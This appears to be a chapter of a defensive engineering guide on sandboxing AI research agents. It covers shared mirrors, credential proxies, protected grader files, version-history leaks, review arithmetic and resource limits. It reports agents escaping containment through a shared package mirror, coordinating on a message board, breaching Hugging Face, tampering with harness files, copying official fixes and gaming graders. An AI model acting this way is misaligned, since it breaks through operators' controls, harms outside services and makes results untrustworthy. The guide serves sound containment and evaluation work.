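5. Look for paths to the internet that avoid the allowlist, and for places where one run can leave something that another can read.

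The first step includes local MCP servers. Docker warns that these run on the host even if the agent calling them is in a microVM.

Suppose the protein-stability agent uses a mirror that the research group already runs for its 40 agents. The graph then looks like this:

```
Virtual machine
├── Proxy
│   ├── UniProt
│   ├── Protein Data Bank ──> any web address (one kind of search)
│   ├── Semantic Scholar
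│   └── Package mirror ──> the internet, the group's internal network
└── Harness
    ├── Model provider
    └── Grader, logs, spending counter
```

The harness belongs in the graph because it reads the sandbox's output, even though it opens the connection itself. The proxy already blocks Protein Data Bank searches that contain a web address. The remaining problem is the mirror, whose machine can connect to any website and to the group's file servers without going through the proxy's rules. All 40 agents use the mirror, so one agent may be able to leave something there for another. The same is true of the proxy's cache of structure files if the agents share it.

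### How a shared mirror failed at OpenAI

OpenAI ran its training and test agents in separate containers and did not intend them to communicate. Many of them installed software through the same copy of Artifactory, a package mirror made by JFrog. According to OpenAI, these agents shared a credential that let them store files on the mirror as well as download packages. The mirror could connect to the internet, and its software had several unknown flaws.

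The earliest file OpenAI knows an agent wrote there dates from April 20, 2026. In May, the agents' notes about missing files grew into a message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. In late June, agents in a test of hacking ability gained administrator rights over the mirror, and on July 4 their heavy use made it unavailable.

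OpenAI rebuilt the mirror on July 5 and 6, removing the shared credential from new runs, blocking the vulnerable functions and restricting the types of requests agents could make. The tests resumed on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet again and started a new message board. Over the following days, they exploited further flaws in the mirror and used credentials they found online to break into part of Hugging Face's production systems.

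Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents no longer had the common credential, but the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough, because Artifactory is not designed to keep its users' activity separate.

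Most of the agents on the board were stuck. The test, ExploitGym, asks a model to exploit given flaws in software, and some of its tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. According to METR, the agents with impossible tasks shared the goal of finding a general way to fool the automatic scorer. A shared service is one of the few things a stuck agent can still explore, so operators should expect most of the probing to come from runs that can't succeed.

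### What OpenAI changed, and whether it is enough

On July 20, OpenAI required microVMs for all workloads in this research environment and at first blocked all their outgoing traffic. It also cut off access to Artifactory and later removed it from the environment altogether. Its longer-term plan has three parts:

- High-risk or untrusted code has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- Two independent layers control the network, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster of machines. Further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.
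- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing every supporting service that these sandboxes can still reach.

On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. The network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent got out through the package mirror instead. A stronger sandbox would not have closed that route.

A security engineer argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) that the incident was a classic failure to separate systems. The agents were isolated from each other, but all of them could reach one component with network access. But *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports a view among researchers that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

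Horatau is right about the design, since none of the conditions was new to security engineers. But ordinary maintenance isn't enough, as the July repair shows. OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about, and agents reached the internet through the rebuilt mirror about two days later. In August, JFrog listed another flaw, which let a logged-in user write files outside the intended folder. In September, The Stack reported that attackers were exploiting yet another, which could give administrator rights to someone without a login.

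Operators should install these fixes quickly and check the mirror's settings. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026), JFrog wrote that attackers could combine several of the flaws it had fixed into a critical attack if anonymous access was on. That setting is off by default. Even with these precautions, it is safer to assume that a capable agent will eventually compromise the mirror, so operators have to limit what it could gain by doing so.

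### Read-only mirrors

The first remedy is to make the mirror read-only. Removing upload permission isn't enough, because most mirrors are caches. When a sandbox requests a package that the mirror doesn't have, the mirror opens an outside connection, downloads the package and keeps a copy, so the request changes what the mirror stores. METR explains that agents at OpenAI could notice each other's package installations before they had exchanged any messages.

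A mirror is read-only in practice if it serves a fixed set of files. The operator downloads the packages on another machine, copies them to a plain web server, and blocks all outbound connections from that server. The server needs no accounts, upload function or internet access. An agent that takes it over gets packages it could have downloaded anyway, but it might be able to alter them for other runs, so the operator should keep the files on a disk that the server can't write to.

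The drawback is that an agent can't install a package nobody expected it to need. If this happens often, each run can have its own caching mirror in a small virtual machine, which the operator deletes after the run. The mirror may connect only to `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`, the two hosts that *Tracekit Box* lists for Python packages. The mirror can still have flaws, but it holds no messages from other agents and has no route to the internal network.

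### A separate identity for each run

If all runs use the same credential, the mirror's log can't show which of them uploaded a file. The operator also can't revoke one run's access without cutting off the rest. Each run should therefore get its own download-only account when it starts and lose it when it ends. If a service has no accounts, the proxy can identify the run by the virtual machine that sent the request.

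The agent also needs an identity separate from those of the trusted services around it. Eykholt and colleagues report that existing monitoring in the IBM tests did not flag malicious activity because the activity came from trusted internal services rather than outside addresses. They recommend basing permissions on context, such as the current task and who owns the data, because whoever assigns a fixed role can't anticipate what an agent will do.

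Deleting an account may not end access at once. One flaw on JFrog's list left a deleted user's credentials valid for a short time under certain conditions, so when a run ends, the operator should cut its network connection as well as delete its account. Separate accounts also do not stop agents from communicating through software that mixes their activity, as Artifactory did.

### No shared writable storage

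Any folder, cache or database that two runs can both write to can carry messages and files between them, even if the runs don't overlap. OpenAI found that on July 19, agents powered by a different model recovered key material that earlier agents had left in parts of the mirror's cache readable without a login, and used it to regain administrator rights. In another case, an agent replaced a trusted item in the cache with its own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run had used the replacement, but a shared cache makes this kind of sabotage possible.

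Shared storage can be easy to miss. The second product that Eykholt and colleagues tested, a platform for building chatbots, kept data in its containers' storage from one instance to the next, so one user might have been able to read another user's data.

Docker Sandboxes can share a folder of skills, which are instructions and scripts that agents load when they need them. If one sandbox can write to this folder, it can change what an agent in another sandbox later runs. Docker says this puts all the sandboxes that share the folder inside the same trust boundary. Its documentation is inconsistent about the default, describing the folder as read-only in one place and as writable unless the user opts out in another. Existing sandboxes keep their old setting until the user recreates them, so an operator should check each one.

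Every run should start with its own empty disk, which the operator deletes afterward. If a later run needs the results, the harness can copy them out, have a person or program check them, and provide them as read-only files. Similarly, the operator can fill a shared cache of database records before the runs start and prevent agents' requests from adding to it. Agents may then download some records twice, which is a minor problem unless the database's rate limit is tight.

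### Short-lived credentials

A leaked credential works until it expires or someone revokes it. OpenAI reports that on July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, and that all of them still worked. The mirror had issued access tokens that were valid for a year.

For a 24-hour run, the operator can use credentials that last an hour and have a program outside the sandbox renew them. Docker's credential proxy can fetch a key from a password manager or another program on the host when it needs one. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy then keeps the key for 55 minutes by default, though the operator can set it to fetch the key for every use. With the default setting, the proxy may keep using an old key for almost an hour after the operator has replaced it. The service that issued the key determines when it expires, whichever setting the operator chooses.

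Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft but may not prevent it. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours, so a credential valid for a day would have stayed valid the whole time. Expiry also doesn't help if the thief has the key that signs new credentials, as some of the agents did with OpenAI's mirror. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is safer.

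### A proxy that adds the secret

Some databases require a key, and a script has to send it with each request. A proxy can add the key after the request has left the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* does this in five steps:

1. The operator gives the real key to a program on the host and names the exact hosts that may receive it. The operator also names one header, which is a labeled field at the start of a web request. The default is `Authorization`, where most services expect a key.
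2. The sandbox gets a random placeholder. The agent's software sends the placeholder as if it were the key.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks the host and the header. If both match, it swaps the placeholder for the real key and logs the key's name and destination, but not its value.
4. If the placeholder or the key appears anywhere else in traffic that the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request.
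5. If the database's reply contains the key, in plain form or in one of several common encodings, the proxy masks it before passing the reply on.

In a test, a permitted server received the real key while the sandbox held only the placeholder. The proxy blocked the placeholder when it appeared in a different header. The developer also tested the proxy and other parts of the system with large amounts of malformed input and found nine bugs. The most serious could have sent a real key to the wrong site while the log showed the right one. All nine are fixed, but a proxy that holds every key needs this kind of testing.

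The agent can't read the key, but it can still do anything on the permitted host that the key allows, so the operator should choose a key with as few permissions as possible. Some permitted hosts, such as the public proxy for Go packages, fetch files for their users, and an agent can pass data through them to a domain of its choice. This is transitive access again, and the only fix in Tracekit Box's documentation is a shorter allowlist. A placeholder could also leave the sandbox in traffic that its proxy doesn't decrypt, though it would be useless to whoever received it.

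Anyone who controls the host can obtain the keys. Nobody has yet tested the system with a capable agent that was trying to escape. The system also doesn't support GPUs, so the protein-stability agent can't run in it.

Docker's proxy works similarly. For services it supports by default, the sandbox holds only a dummy value such as `proxy-managed`, and the proxy overwrites the header that carries the key. For other services, the user can define a custom secret with a generated placeholder, much as in Tracekit Box.

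| | Tracekit Box | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts that can receive the key | Exact names only | A preset list for each known service; custom secrets can use wildcards |
| Sandboxes that can use it | One | All by default, or one if the user says so |
| Placeholder in the wrong header | Blocks the request if it can read it | Sends the placeholder unchanged |
| Key in a reply | Masks it on all traffic it reads | Masks it for custom secrets only |

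The preset lists can be broad. The GitHub list includes `gist.github.com`, where people publish snippets of text, so an agent may be able to post there with the user's token. Docker also warns that masking can't guarantee secrecy. Masking doesn't cover WebSocket messages, for instance, or a key that the service splits across several fields. The OAuth passthrough option sends the real login token into the sandbox. The proxy never adds keys to unencrypted HTTP requests, but it doesn't remove keys that the agent's software puts there.

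Other secrets bypass the proxy. By default, Docker forwards the host's SSH agent, which holds the user's private login keys, to the sandbox. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can use the agent to log in to servers or sign data with them. In clone mode, the sandbox can also read every file in the project folder, including `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords. Before an unattended run, the operator should turn off SSH forwarding and move `.env` files out of the project folder.

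If a third-party extension needs a key that nobody has approved, Docker withholds the key, prints a warning and starts the sandbox anyway. In an overnight run, the agent may then spend hours trying to work around failed logins, so the operator should approve the key in advance.

### The protein-stability agent's mirror and keys

The protein-stability agent doesn't need the group's mirror. A trial run shows which packages it installs, and the operator can put these and their dependencies in a folder on the read-only disk with the training measurements, where Python's installer, `pip`, can install them. The operator then deletes rule 4, which allowed access to the mirror, and this removes the path from the agent to the group's internal network from the graph. If the agent needs another package, it calls `request_access`, as it would for a missing data file.

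The proxy keeps a separate cache of structure files for this run. It already decrypts requests to the databases, so adding a database key to the proxy exposes no further traffic.

If the operator later adds NCBI to the allowlist, the NCBI key will need a special rule, because it goes in the URL, and Tracekit Box and Docker insert keys only into headers. The group's 40 agents would have to share that key, so the proxy should log each run's requests separately.

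## Protecting and checking the files an agent edits

The firewall and the proxy limit what the protein-stability agent can reach outside its virtual machine. Inside the machine, the agent edits files all day, and some of them could affect its score, the record of its actions or, as with the AI Scientist, its time limit.

### Three classes of file

Before the run, the operator can sort the project's files into three classes: free, review and protected. The agent may edit free files without any check. It may also edit review files, but a program or a person has to check those changes before anyone relies on the results. It can't change protected files or, in some cases, read them.

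The worst possible edit to a file is a useful guide to its class. If that edit could only make the agent's predictions worse, the file can be free, because the final score will show the damage. If it could change how the grader calculates the score, or hide what the agent did, the file should be protected. The review class is for files that the agent could edit harmfully but may also have a good reason to change.

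| File | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training scripts, downloaded structures, trained models, notes | Free | Mistakes lower the score, so the operator will see them |
| Practice copy of the evaluation script | Free | Edits affect only the agent's own estimate of its score |
| Script that sets aside some training measurements for practice tests | Review | A mistake here makes the practice scores too high |
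| List of installed packages | Review | A new package brings in code by strangers |
| List of excluded measurements | Review | Leaving out difficult proteins can make a method look better than it is |
| Final report | Review | Its numbers have to match the recorded results |
| Training measurements, supplied packages | Protected, readable | Every later result depends on them |
| Time limit, spending cap, network allowlist | Protected, readable | The agent can plan around them but must not change them |
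| Official evaluation script | Protected | It produces the score |
| Held-out measurements | Protected, unreadable | They are the answers |
| Logs and saved copies of edits | Protected, unreadable | They are the evidence, and they may contain answers |

The evaluation script appears twice because the agent needs a practice copy that shows how the operator will score its predictions. The agent can run this copy any number of times to test its methods on some of the training measurements. The official script stays outside the virtual machine.

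AutoResearchClaw automatically checks the numbers in its final report, a method other operators could copy. According to Liu and colleagues, the system records every value its experiments produce in a registry that the writing agent can read but not modify. A program then compares each number in the draft with the registry and rejects the draft if the abstract or results section contains a number without a match. This catches invented results, but not real numbers from badly designed experiments.

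### Read-only files

Mounting a disk or folder attaches it to the tree of files visible to a program. If the operator mounts it read-only, the kernel blocks all writes to it.

The strength of this protection depends on which kernel blocks writes. A read-only folder in a container is safe as long as the agent's code lacks the right to change mounts. The protein-stability agent's training measurements are better protected because the host presents the whole virtual disk as read-only. Even an agent that took over the virtual machine's kernel couldn't write to the disk.

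AutoResearchClaw requires experiments to report their results through a small, read-only Python module, so an agent can't rewrite the reporting functions on disk. But the module runs in the same process as the experiment, so the generated code can still change the module in memory or pass it a number it never measured. A read-only file is enough against careless edits, but the score itself should come from outside the experiment.

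### A grader the agent never touched

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning trained groups of agents on 147 sets of tasks, called environments. The agents in a group share an administrator account in a gVisor sandbox. The team assumes the agents can change almost any file there, including the compiler and the program that runs their commands, so it trusts nothing inside the sandbox. It keeps reference answers on a separate server and adds hidden tests to the sandbox only when an agent submits its work.

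For the protein-stability agent, the operator can separate grading from the agent's machine completely:

1. After 24 hours, the harness stops the agent's processes and copies out the finished prediction program.
2. The operator starts a new virtual machine from a stored image, with no network. It receives the program and the list of held-out mutations, but not the measurements.
3. The program writes one predicted value for each mutation to a text file. The harness copies the file out and deletes the machine.
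4. On the operator's side, the official evaluation script checks that every mutation appears exactly once and that every value is an ordinary number. It then compares the predictions with the measurements.

The last two steps keep the agent's code and the answers apart. Zarov and colleagues considered grading on the server that holds their reference answers, which would have made tampering in the sandbox irrelevant. They rejected this because code under the agent's control would have run next to the answers, with network access. A protein prediction is a number, so the operator can score it without running the agent's code. Keeping the code and answers apart is harder when the agent produces a program that the grader has to run.

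A fresh machine limits what a submitted program can do, but the program can still contain stored answers. In one Avalon-M1 task, agents had to build a compiler, which the grader tested on public example programs with only the names and spacing changed. A submission with stored outputs passed all 518 tests and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. The team fixed this completely by generating new test programs each time. For protein tasks, the equivalent is to use unpublished measurements.

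Even a grader the agent hasn't changed can give a useless answer a high score. In another Avalon-M1 task, 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly the same score, because giving the same response every time scored 75% as high as the best honest result. Most single amino-acid swaps make a protein less stable, so a grader that only counts correct guesses of "more stable" or "less stable" would give a high score to a program that always answers "less stable". The operator should grade a few such trivial programs before the run and adjust the scoring until they score about zero.

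### DSec's file rules

Some protected files must be in the sandbox, such as those of the program that carries out the harness's commands. On DeepSeek's DSec platform, this program kept logs inside the sandbox and received requests through a socket, a communication channel between programs. Huang and colleagues report that agents searched the logs for leftover answers and tried to send the program fake user requests. Some also tried to replace a system file the program relied on.

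DeepSeek responded by using AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can access. Ordinary file permissions don't stop root, but the kernel applies AppArmor's rules to root as well. DSec's rules control which files the agent's processes can read or write and which sockets they can use, including the command program's logs and sockets.

The rules are only a partial defense. An agent later tried to get around them through a file-system function, damaged the records and forced the file system to shut down. Huang and colleagues say the rules don't protect against kernel bugs, and their experiments don't measure how many attempts the rules stop.

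The protein-stability agent needs fewer such rules because its code runs in a container that cannot access the command program's folder, and its logs are outside the virtual machine. AppArmor would still be a useful second barrier if someone later shared the wrong folder with the container.

### Hiding the version history

Most software projects use Git, a program that stores the project's version history in a hidden folder. Benchmarks for coding agents often take an old bug from a public project and ask the agent to fix it. If the history in the agent's copy includes versions from after the bug was fixed, the official fix is on the agent's disk.

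In the Arctic-SWE work, Liu and colleagues trained a small model without removing the later versions. The share of its attempts that looked at versions after the one in the task rose from about 5% at training step 10 to 99% by step 200. Doing so raised the reward, so training reinforced it.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor deletes the version history before the agent starts, creates a new one with a single version, and restores the original only for scoring. The Arctic-SWE system instead removes the later versions from the existing history. A removal step can fail without stopping the run, and in one case the team noticed only after 240 training steps that the history was still there. The system now confirms after removal that no branches, tags or links to outside copies remain.

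The effect of access to the history varies between models and setups. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing future versions from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost between 3 and 4 points, and other models hardly changed. Jain found a drop of less than 1 point for Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark, although Cursor had also restricted the network. Different instructions may explain part of the gap. In *Dissecting model behavior*, access to the history raised the scores of two Qwen models by 17% and 21% when they were told to inspect it.

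Closing one route can also lead agents to use another. After Zarov and colleagues removed the history from one set of tasks, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or its official fix from GitHub. The average score was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the rest.

The protein-stability agent's starting code may come from the research group's repository, where later versions could include a colleague's finished model or a table of results. The operator should give the agent a copy that contains only the starting version. The network allowlist already blocks GitHub.

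### Hashes and recorded edits

Even good protections can fail unnoticed. Zarov and colleagues found that an inner sandbox in their grader had never started and the grader had been running submissions with full access to the file system. The problem came to light because a database server that was supposed to be written entirely in Rust relied on Python. Operators therefore also need ways to detect changes.

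A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. If even one character changes, the hash is completely different. Before the run, the operator can store the hashes of all protected files outside the virtual machine, then calculate them again later and compare the two sets.

If the program that calculates the hashes runs in the sandbox, an agent with administrator rights could change it and make the comparison unreliable. Zarov and colleagues considered uploading their own checking program, but the agent would still have controlled the shell that ran it. Instead, their server requests a list of important files and when each was last changed, and compares it with a list from the start of the session. They acknowledge that an agent could defeat this by replacing several tools in a coordinated way, though they haven't seen it happen.

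If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the operator can take a snapshot of its disk and calculate the file hashes on a separate, disposable machine, without using any software from the agent's machine.

A hash shows that a file has changed, but not how. To show how, the harness can record a diff, a list of the lines added and removed since the previous version. After each command, it compares the text files in the workspace with their previous versions and saves the diff with the other logs, outside the virtual machine. For large files, such as trained models, it saves only the size and the hash.

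The harness has to compare the files themselves, because logging only the agent's file-editing tool would miss changes made by scripts. If a single command changes a file and then restores it, the comparison shows no difference, which is another reason to make important files read-only.

### Edits that deserve a flag

Nobody can read every diff from a 24-hour run, so the harness needs rules to flag suspicious ones, though each rule will also flag some legitimate edits.

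| Edit to | What the rule looks for | Possible honest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | A deleted test, or an expected value changed to match the program's output | The old test was wrong |
| Time limits | A higher time-out, or a process that keeps running after its command ends | Training takes longer than planned |
| Dependencies | A new package, or a change inside an installed one | The package has a bug |
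| Monitoring code | Removed logging, hidden error messages, a stopped monitoring process | A library prints thousands of useless warnings |

Unusual results can also be a sign that an agent took a shortcut. At the AI company Poolside, a model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, with no similar jump on other benchmarks. According to Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the team became suspicious and soon found the shortcut. Zarov and colleagues look for large groups of identical scores and examine the three best sessions in every environment, reconstructing the submitted work from the recorded edits. Checking the best results first is sensible because a successful shortcut usually produces a high score, and because people are most likely to use those results.

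### Checking code before it runs

AutoResearchClaw also inspects an experiment's code before running it. It converts the code into a syntax tree, an outline of the program's structure that shows which functions it calls and which modules it imports. If the conversion fails, the code contains a syntax error. The system then searches the tree for forbidden functions, such as those that start other programs or delete whole folders, and compares the imports with lists of banned and permitted modules. It blocks the experiment for serious violations and logs minor ones.

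The system also checks for scientific mistakes. It searches for results written directly into the code and for supposedly different versions of an experiment that are identical, which would make comparing them meaningless.

A list of forbidden functions is a weak boundary because it blocks functions by name, and a program can do the same damage with functions that aren't on the list. Many ordinary scientific libraries can start programs, delete files or open network connections, and the list's author would have to know about all of them. A Python program can also choose which function to call while it is running, so the function's name may not appear in the code.

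Similar checks can be much stronger in other languages. For tasks in Rust, Zarov and colleagues set the compiler to reject all code marked "unsafe", which could otherwise bypass their other checks; Python has no comparable setting. They then check that the compiled program doesn't use any function that starts another program.

Lists of banned modules also block legitimate work. AutoResearchClaw bans `requests` and `urllib`, two common Python modules for downloading data, because its experiments run offline. The protein-stability agent needs one of them to fetch structures. The ban would suit that agent's final prediction program, which doesn't need a network, but not the 24 hours of research before it.

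Code checks are still worth having because they take very little time and can catch mistakes before they run, such as an accidental command to delete a folder or a broken script that would waste an hour on the GPU. Reviewers can also use the results to decide where to look. But the operator shouldn't rely on these checks to stop a program from doing harm that the sandbox would allow.

### Checking packages before installing them

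*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of more than 50 agents that designed three psychology studies, collected data from 288 people recruited online and wrote the papers. Researchers checked and launched the recruitment by hand, but the agents chose Python packages and wrote and ran the analysis code themselves.

Before installing a package, the system checks whether it is on a list of banned or approved packages and whether its name is a slight misspelling of a well-known one, a common trick for spreading malicious code. It also examines the package's popularity, publisher, description and release history. It repeats these checks for every package that the first one depends on, because a single analysis library can bring in dozens of packages that the agent never chose.

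Wehr and colleagues don't report how well these checks work. The checks should catch most recent fake packages, which have few users and a short history. They would probably do much less against an attacker who takes over an established package, because its popularity and history would still look normal. To guard against this, an operator can approve exact versions and record their hashes, so that the installer refuses a file that has changed.

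The system installs packages in a Python virtual environment, which is only a separate folder of packages for one project and doesn't restrict what the packages can do.

The protein-stability agent installs packages from a fixed folder, so the operator can do these checks before the run and investigate any doubtful cases. If the agent requests another package through `request_access`, the same checks can help the reviewer decide whether to approve it.

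### How often agents take shortcuts

The size of the problem depends heavily on the task and on what each study counted. In the Cursor audit that the Arctic-SWE paper cites, a model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro tasks, without seeing whether they had succeeded. Opus copied the official fix from the public web in 57% of the 731 attempts and took it from the project's history in 9%. The Arctic-SWE paper incorrectly presents the 57% as a share of only the improper attempts.

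Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, or about 55% of all the tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points once Cursor had closed both routes, so it could probably have solved most of those tasks by itself. Agents take shortcuts when they are stuck, as at OpenAI, but apparently also when a shortcut is easier. Looking up a fix is normal for a programmer, so these figures don't measure dishonesty, but they do show that the score measured something other than the ability to fix bugs.

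*Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025) studied tasks in which a model has to make software run faster. In up to 30% of its attempts, a model gamed the benchmark in ways that the correctness tests didn't catch.

At General Reasoning, many of the faults were in the tasks. Zarov and colleagues found that 60 environments revealed some form of the reference answer, usually in feedback or error messages. During training, they merged 305 fixes for these and other problems. They first discovered many types of fault by watching what the agents did rather than by reading the code.

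In December 2026, Gray Swan published cheating rates for leading models across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Choosing a different model could greatly reduce cheating, although the rates in an operator's own tasks may be quite different.

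Clear rules don't reliably stop models from taking prohibited actions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's tests of hacking skills, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions to them.

### The arithmetic of review

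Suppose the research group's 40 agents each make 250 edits, or 10,000 in all, and 0.5% of the edits are tampering. That rate is much lower than most of the rates above, but those are per attempt, and one attempt can include hundreds of edits. Suppose also that a reviewing program detects 90% of the tampering and wrongly flags 2% of the honest edits.

The program flags 45 of the 50 cases of tampering. It also flags 199 (2%) of the 9,950 honest edits. A person then has 244 flagged edits to check, of which 45 (about 18%) are tampering. At 5 minutes each, checking them takes about 20 hours.

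Most flags are false alarms because honest edits are much more common than tampering. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would catch only 4 or 5 more cases, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would remove 179 false alarms. If tampering were ten times rarer, only about 2% of the flags would be real. A reviewer who sees almost nothing but false alarms will probably stop reading carefully, as Claude Code's users did with permission requests.

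Protecting files before checking edits changes these numbers. Suppose that 40 of the 50 tampering edits target protected files. The sandbox blocks them, so nobody has to detect them afterward. Of the remaining 9,960 edits, suppose that 8,960 are to free files, which need no review, and 1,000 are to files in the review class, including the other 10 tampering edits.

| | Review everything | Protect files first |
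|---|---|---|
| Edits to review | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Tampering among them | 50 | 10 |
| Real cases flagged | 45 | 9 |
| False alarms | 199 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are real | 18% | 31% |
| Time at 5 minutes per flag | 20 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Tampering missed | 5 | 1 |

The person has 29 flags to check instead of 244, although the reviewing program is no better than before. The benefit depends on sorting the files correctly, because nobody will check a file in the free class even if it can affect the score.

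### Review by rule, model and person

| Reviewer | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Checking every edit for known signs, such as a changed time-out | Can't judge the purpose of an edit and misses anything its author didn't expect |
| Model | Reading flagged edits in context, along with the best results | Makes mistakes that are hard to predict, and the agent's text may mislead it |
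| Person | Deciding unclear cases and whether to use a result | Slow, expensive and easily tired by false alarms |

Models have become fairly good reviewers. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave agents programming tasks in which cheating was easy, and compared three ways of detecting it: a model as judge, a check for edited test files, and extra tests that the agents couldn't see. It also compared the results with human review. The model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

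For the faster-software tasks, the reviewing model receives the tests, an expert's solution, the agent's solution and a short list of what counts as cheating, according to a forum version of *Hungry, hungry reward hackers*. It judges each case several times, and the majority verdict decides. At the rates used above, a majority of three independent votes would detect about 97% of the tampering and wrongly flag about 0.1% of the honest edits. In practice, the gain is smaller, because a model that misreads an edit once is likely to misread it again.

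The operator also has to measure how often the reviewing model is wrong. AISI revised its reviewing model several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The institute still treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had people confirm every successful case of cheating that it reported. Checking flagged cases by hand removes false alarms, but NIST warns that its reviewing tool may have missed other cases.

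For the protein-stability agent, a rule, a model and a person can check an edit in sequence. Suppose that at 2 a.m. the agent adds 12 proteins to the list of excluded measurements. A rule flags the edit because the file is in the review class. A model then reads the diff, the agent's explanation and the practice scores, and finds that the agent predicted all 12 proteins badly before it excluded them. The agent can keep working, since excluding training data does no lasting damage, but the harness marks every later practice score as provisional. In the morning, a person looks up the 12 proteins and keeps the exclusion if the original measurements were faulty. Otherwise, the person restores the measurements and reruns the practice tests.

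## Limiting compute, storage and spending, and detecting runaway loops

Stopping an agent from editing its resource limits helps only if every resource that can run out has a limit. The protein-stability agent could use up its disk, its 24 hours or its $300 through an ordinary bug, without touching a protected file. A run that gets stuck after two hours can also waste the other 22 without exceeding any limit, so the operator needs rules for detecting stuck runs early.

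### What happens at each cgroup limit

On Linux, a cgroup is a group of processes whose resource use the kernel measures and limits as a whole. Any process that a member starts joins the same group, so a script can't get around the group's limits by starting another script. Groups can contain smaller groups, and a limit on the larger group covers everything inside it.

| Setting | What it limits | What the kernel does at the limit | What the agent sees |
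|---|---|---|---|
| `cpu.max` | Processor time per short period, such as 800 milliseconds in every 100 for eight cores | Pauses the processes until the next period | Slow code, no error |
| `memory.high` | Memory, as a soft limit | Slows the processes and tries to free memory | Slow code, no error |
| `memory.max` | Memory, as a hard limit | Kills a process if it can't free enough memory | A script that stops, often with only the word "Killed" |
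| `pids.max` | Processes and threads | Refuses to start another | "Resource temporarily unavailable" or "can't start new thread" |
| `io.max` | Data or operations per second on one disk | Delays reads and writes | Slow code, no error |

An agent can easily misread these signs. If a training script dies without explanation, the agent may look for a bug that isn't there and rerun the script, only for it to die again. The kernel counts how often each group hits its memory and process limits, so the harness can read the counters and tell the agent which limit stopped the script.

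When memory runs out, the kernel may kill only one of a job's processes, and the others may then wait for it forever. The setting `memory.oom.group` makes the kernel kill every process in the control group (cgroup). The harness has to put each command in its own cgroup inside the container's cgroup so that this ends only the failed job.

Memory is the hardest of these limits to set when many agents share a machine. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of Claude Code on software tasks, with no limits in place. The agent program used a steady 185 MB or so, and tests and package installations added bursts that lasted a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB. A hard limit near the average would have killed that run, and a limit near the peak would have left more than 90% of the memory unused most of the time.

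Slowing an agent down doesn't free the memory it already holds. Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, describe a coding agent that kept about 150 MB while it waited for the model, after a burst of 469 MB. When the host runs short of memory, their system deletes idle sandboxes and rebuilds them for the next command, but only if everything the agent needs is saved outside the sandbox's running processes. In tests where demand reached 8.6 times the available memory, every task still succeeded. A group with 40 agents on a few machines might need something like this, but an agent with a virtual machine to itself can have nearly all of its memory.

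### Disk space, time and GPU hours

`io.max` limits how fast code writes, but not how much. A script limited to 100 MB a second could still fill 200 GB in 33 minutes. A file-system quota or a separate disk of fixed size can limit the total. Code that reaches the limit gets an error such as "No space left on device", and any file it was writing may be incomplete. The agent's workspace should have its own quota, so that filling it doesn't stop the operating system from writing its files.

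Checkpoints fill disks quickly. The AI Scientist's took up nearly a terabyte. If the protein-stability agent's training script saved 500 MB at every step, it would fill the 200 GB disk after 400 steps, or in under seven minutes at one step a second. If it kept only the two latest checkpoints and the best one, it would need 1.5 GB however long it ran. The harness can catch such mistakes by dividing the free space by the recent growth rate and warning the agent if the disk will be full within an hour. Unpacking a large dataset will sometimes trigger the warning too, but that growth soon stops.

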